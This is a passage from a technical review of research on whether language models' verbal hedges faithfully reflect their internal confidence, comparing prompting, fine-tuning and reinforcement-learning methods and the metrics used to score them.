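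These models are now obsolete, but their successors had much the same problem. In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets, including mathematics and science questions. Average cMFG was between 0.36 and 0.54 without an instruction to hedge, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each dataset. No single prompt wording was best for all the models. Only two of the 16 were significantly more decisive on datasets where their confidence was higher.

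For 2026, the best figures come from Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*.

| Model | cMFG | cMFG* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Leading models therefore score about 0.5 to 0.7, even with a prompt designed to improve their hedging. That is below the 0.75 a model could get by calling everything a fifty-fifty guess. All three models now have successors, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could, which may have lowered the scores. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites two studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better.

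The second column shows cMFG*, a revised measure that deals with empty groups. Suppose a model's confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1, and its hedges match it perfectly. Six of the ten groups in the original measure are then empty. If each counts as 0.5, the model scores only 0.70. cMFG* forms groups with equal numbers of answers and weights each by how much of the confidence scale it covers, ignoring any part outside the model's range, so this model would score 1. But a model with the same range that never hedged would score about 0.8, so the baseline for cMFG* is higher when the range is narrow.

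### When a model is consistently wrong

A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a perfect score for faithfulness if it states that answer without hedging. Yona, Aharoni and Geva imagine a model that learned a falsehood from conspiracy channels and is very confident of it. Factual calibration would require this model to hedge strongly, because the claim is wrong.

The researchers accept this consequence. They argue that such a hedge would misrepresent the model's internal state, and that factual calibration may be too much to expect of a model. A model can hedge its errors more than its correct answers only if it can distinguish the two. If it can't, it has to hedge everything equally, and the hedges don't help readers judge any particular answer.

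Yona and colleagues develop this argument in their 2026 paper. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. To be useful for that, confidence has to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure is ROC AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In published work on factual questions, it mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85.

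This means that a model that refuses to answer when in doubt also withholds many correct answers. In a simulation with an AUC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate, reducing errors to 5% by declining doubtful questions would mean withholding 52% of the correct answers. With an AUC of 0.85, the loss would still be about 28%. A model that hedges can still offer those answers as possibilities. Yona and colleagues use the term "honest mistakes" for errors that a model states with genuine confidence, which only better knowledge can fix.

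This argument is good on what models can realistically learn to do but less convincing on what readers need. Decisiveness is defined by how likely a reader thinks a claim is to be true, while intrinsic confidence measures only how likely the model is to repeat it. Yona and colleagues want "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, but few users would read it that way. Someone who asks the conspiracy model a question will believe the falsehood as firmly as the wording suggests, and the measure gives this a perfect score.

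Consistency is still some evidence of truth. One study that Yona and colleagues cite used a consistency-based measure and found an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Faithful hedging should therefore warn readers about many of the errors models make when they guess, but it can't warn them about errors a model makes every time.

A critic might also object that the measure relies on how people interpret hedges. A model might consistently use "perhaps" for claims it is nearly sure of, so someone who learned its habits could still work out its confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They calculated a model's average confidence when it used each hedge, then checked how well this average predicted its confidence in new sentences with the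 same hedge.

On new questions from the same dataset, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets, it was between 0.12 and 0.29. Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across datasets, partly because the ranking included sentences without any hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. These two models distinguish hedging from not hedging, but how they use a particular hedge on one subject is a poor guide to how they use it on another.

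### Prompts about self-awareness

MetaFaith, the method the 2025 study is named after, uses only prompts, so it works with models whose weights are not public. It draws on the psychological idea of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. A language model, such as GPT-4o, receives a master prompt and writes system prompts that another model uses for every question. The most successful version describes the model as highly aware of its own certainty and includes examples of hedges.

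Liu and colleagues tried 20 prompts of this kind, and the exact wording made little difference. On PopQA, GPT-4o Mini scored 0.57 with a simple request to hedge and 0.75 with these prompts, while Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.53 to about 0.73. People preferred the answers produced with MetaFaith to those from the simple request in 83% of cases.

In the researchers' own test, the examples of hedges contributed more than the description of self-awareness, which they call crucial. Prompts with the examples alone achieved between half and three quarters of the improvement, depending on the model. A simple list of suitable phrases may be enough for many purposes.

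The gains were also smaller in the 2026 reinforcement learning study, which tested MetaFaith on two models with about eight billion parameters. MetaFaith raised cMFG* from 0.60 to 0.67 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.54 to 0.63 for Qwen3, while accuracy fell by three or four points. Even the best score on PopQA only equals that of a model that expresses 50% confidence in every answer.

The 2025 study also reports that methods for factual calibration can harm faithful calibration. Two of the three methods tested, when combined with a simple hedging prompt, reduced cMFG from between 0.51 and 0.62 to below 0.30. The third, temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence with a single number fitted to data, raised cMFG in half of the tests.

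The very low scores are hard to interpret. If a model has answers at every confidence level, any fixed degree of decisiveness scores at least 0.5, so a score of 0.10 would require hedging much worse than using the same degree for every answer. SAR, one of the two methods, only estimates confidence and doesn't rewrite the answer. A change in the confidence estimates, or too many confidence levels with no answers, is a likelier explanation than worse hedging.

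### Fine-tuning on hedged answers

Eikema and colleagues train models to hedge, using a method they published in October 2025 and call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They first build a set of hedged answers from the model's own output:

1. The model answers a question ten times.
2. A program splits each answer into claims. (The researchers skipped this step in practice, because at least 98% of the answers contained only one.)
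3. An entailment classifier compares each claim with the other nine answers to estimate the model's confidence.
4. A table converts the confidence into a hedge. For example, 0.4 to 0.55 becomes "possible", 0.55 to 0.7 "likely" and above 0.9 "certain". The table is based on research into how people interpret such words.
5. Another language model works the hedge into the answer.

Fine-tuning the model on the results then trains it to produce a suitable hedge without answering ten times. Nobody has to label which answers are correct. Wrong answers stay in the training data, with a hedge that reflects how often the model gives them.

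The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 13B using 5,654 questions from PopQA, which raised its cMFG from 0.52 to 0.78 on other PopQA questions. The fine-tuned model also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two datasets it hadn't trained on. A simpler version, which adds a sentence such as "It is likely" after the answer, reached 0.73 on PopQA. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and fine-tuning took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. Accuracy fell by up to 3.6 percentage points compared with the same model under a plain prompt.

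These scores are high enough to suggest that the hedges follow the model's confidence, but the wording is a problem. The table assigns "impossible" to confidence of 0.1 or less, and the fine-tuned model used this word in about a third of its answers to PopQA questions and "almost impossible" in another fifth. In one sample, the model answered the question about *Two of Us* by saying it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell directed it.

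Someone who is guessing says "I don't know, but it could be Roger Michell", which leaves the question open. "Impossible" is a firm denial, and it would be seriously misleading if the guess were right. The measure doesn't distinguish the two because it has one scale, from certainly false to certainly true, on which low confidence in an answer gets the same score as high confidence that the answer is wrong.

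The method also did less well in the 2026 study, which used it to train models on PopQA and then tested them on ten datasets. It scored 0.66 on cMFG* with Llama and 0.67 with Qwen3, and Qwen3's accuracy fell from 55% to 38%. Eikema and colleagues tested only short factual questions, and they warn that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong.

### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

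In June 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced a method that separates estimating confidence from expressing it. The model first learns to put an accurate number on its confidence, and another model then turns the number into a hedge.

Training begins with a short round of fine-tuning that teaches the model to write a confidence score between 0 and 1 after each sentence. To help choose its own training questions, the model answers questions from PopQA and rates, from 0 to 100, how well the wording of each answer matches its confidence. The researchers keep the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.

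In the main stage, the model writes 32 answers to each question. These show how consistent it is, and they are also the answers that the training rewards or discourages. For a sentence with stated confidence *c* and measured consistency *g*, the faithfulness reward is

1 − (*c* − *g*)²

averaged over the sentences in the answer. Smaller rewards cover accuracy, factual calibration and correct formatting. The faithfulness reward has a weight of 12, accuracy and factual calibration have a weight of 1 each, and the two formatting rewards have a weight of 3 each.

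Suppose the model writes a single wrong sentence with a stated confidence of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.5. The faithfulness reward is 0.84, which contributes 10.08 points after weighting. Factual calibration contributes 0.19, accuracy nothing and formatting 3, for a total of 13.27. If the model had stated 0.5, the total would have been 15.75.

Under these weights, a model with a consistency of 1 and a wrong answer gets the highest reward by stating a confidence of about 0.92. The factual calibration reward favors a confidence of 0, but it is too small to make much difference. The accuracy reward encourages the model to change the answer itself if any of its 32 attempts is correct.

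The self-judgment term is the new part. After writing an answer, the model predicts how well its stated confidence matches its true confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program compares this prediction with the share of sentences in which stated confidence was in fact within 0.1 of consistency:

*Z* = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)²

Ordinary reinforcement learning of this type strengthens answers whose reward is above the average for the question and weakens the others. If an answer's faithfulness reward is above average, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*. It leaves that part unchanged for answers below the average. For example, suppose an answer's faithfulness reward is 0.6 above average and all its confidence scores are close enough, so the actual match is 1. If the model predicted a match of 0.9, *Z* is 0.99 and the advantage grows to about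 1.19. If it predicted 0.2, *Z* is 0.36 and the advantage grows to about 0.82. The model therefore learns most from faithful answers that it recognised as faithful.

A separate rewriting stage produces the text that users see. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite receives the answer, a set of hedges to choose from for each sentence's score, and style instructions. It then works the hedges into the text. The researchers keep this stage separate partly because reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat itself, and the faithfulness measure wouldn't penalise a model for using the same hedge every time. Developers can also adapt the hedges to a new audience without retraining the model.

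The table gives averages over ten datasets for the two eight-billion-parameter models.

| Method | Llama 3.1, cMFG* | Llama 3.1, accuracy | Qwen3, cMFG* | Qwen3, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
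| With self-judgment, numbers only | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| With self-judgment, rewritten as words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The new method is clearly the most faithful of the five, and it doesn't reduce accuracy. Its scores are high at every level of confidence, whereas Faithful Uncertainty Tuning did poorly at low confidence. This is good evidence that the new method's confidence numbers match the model's consistency. The rewriting stage loses almost nothing when it turns those numbers into words.

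It is less certain how much of this comes from self-judgment. The paper reports an improvement of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, but that figure is for Qwen3, where ordinary training slightly reduced faithfulness. For Llama, the improvement is 9%. Ordinary training also often produced gibberish, which could explain some of its low scores. Because the multiplier is never below 1, it strengthens every answer with above-average faithfulness, even when the model's prediction was far off. Comparing the method with a fixed-multiplier version would show what the predictions contribute.

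Liu and colleagues stress that the method works on ten datasets after training on PopQA alone, but only the reinforcement learning was limited to PopQA. The first round of fine-tuning used 200 questions from each of the ten datasets, with confidence scores based on the model's actual consistency, so the model had already been trained on every kind of question in the test. Without this round, Llama still scored about 0.8, while Qwen3's score fell from 0.76 to 0.70 in a version of the method that didn't use the model's ratings to choose questions.

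Llama's ten baseline scores, measured without any added method, are also odd. They match, to two decimal places, those the same model received in the MetaFaith paper. The two sets should differ, because the MetaFaith paper used the older cMFG and the best prompt for each dataset, and the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The improvement is too large for this to change the overall result, but the exact size of Llama's gain is doubtful.

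Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both inserted the hedges and rated how decisive they sounded, so its ratings may fit its choice of hedges better than human readers' ratings would. People compared the rewritten answers with those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning and preferred the rewritten ones at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability. This preference is unsurprising because the Faithful Uncertainty Tuning responses often describe the answer they give as impossible.

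The trained models also scored well above GPT-5 and both Gemini models. This shows that a small model can learn to report its consistency when training rewards it, but it doesn't show that the small model knows more about its limits in general. The larger models had only a prompt to guide them, and they answered much more accurately, with 69% to 78% correct.

### Hedging according to correctness

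Other methods train or edit models so that hedges reflect how often the claims are true. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this by editing finished answers. The system retrieves hedges rather than evidence, so the name is slightly misleading.

First, several model judges estimate the probability readers would assign to an answer being correct. The system keeps both the average and the spread of these estimates, since readers interpret the same phrase differently. It then corrects the average using a formula fitted to answers already marked right or wrong. For instance, if answers that sound 90% certain are right only 60% of the time, it lowers an average of 90% to about 60%. Finally, it searches a prepared list for hedges that give a similar impression, and a language model rewrites the answer with them.

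Yeh and colleagues say their method improves "faithfulness", but they use the word differently. Their score measures how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was right, and it counts a wrong impression more heavily if most readers would share it. Because the score depends on the truth, it is a form of factual calibration, and the conspiracy model would do very badly on it.

On questions like those used to fit the correction, the method improved this score by up to 66% and ordinary calibration by up to 58%. It needs marked answers, so it suits a company with many checked answers better than a general chatbot. If a model sounds equally sure of everything, a correction based on tone alone will add much the same hedge to every answer, which may be right on average but won't help anyone choose between answers. Using the model's consistency or the probabilities of its words instead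 should help the system distinguish between them.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band, Li and colleagues train a model to write long answers that help readers make accurate forecasts. Eikema and colleagues describe the method as combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning so that the hedges reflect how often the claims are correct. For example, a reader might use a model's biography of a scientist to estimate the probability that she was born in Paris. If the biography firmly says Paris but she was born in Lyon, the reader's forecast will be badly wrong. When the model consistently says Paris, training for faithful calibration would reward that firm statement, but training for accurate forecasts would still penalize it because it misleads the reader.

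Eikema and colleagues object that training for correctness can change a model's knowledge, when the aim was only to change how it expresses that knowledge. This is a drawback for researchers who want to study a model's existing confidence, but most users would presumably welcome the change if it made the answers more reliable. Yona and colleagues describe a more serious limit. A model that can't distinguish its errors from its correct answers can't do much to help readers forecast, whatever its training rewards.

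Readers' forecasts would also be a good test of faithful hedging. Human evaluators of MetaFaith and the reinforcement learning method compared pairs of answers and picked the better one. A more useful experiment would give one group hedged answers and another group the same answers without hedges, then count how often each group trusted a wrong answer.
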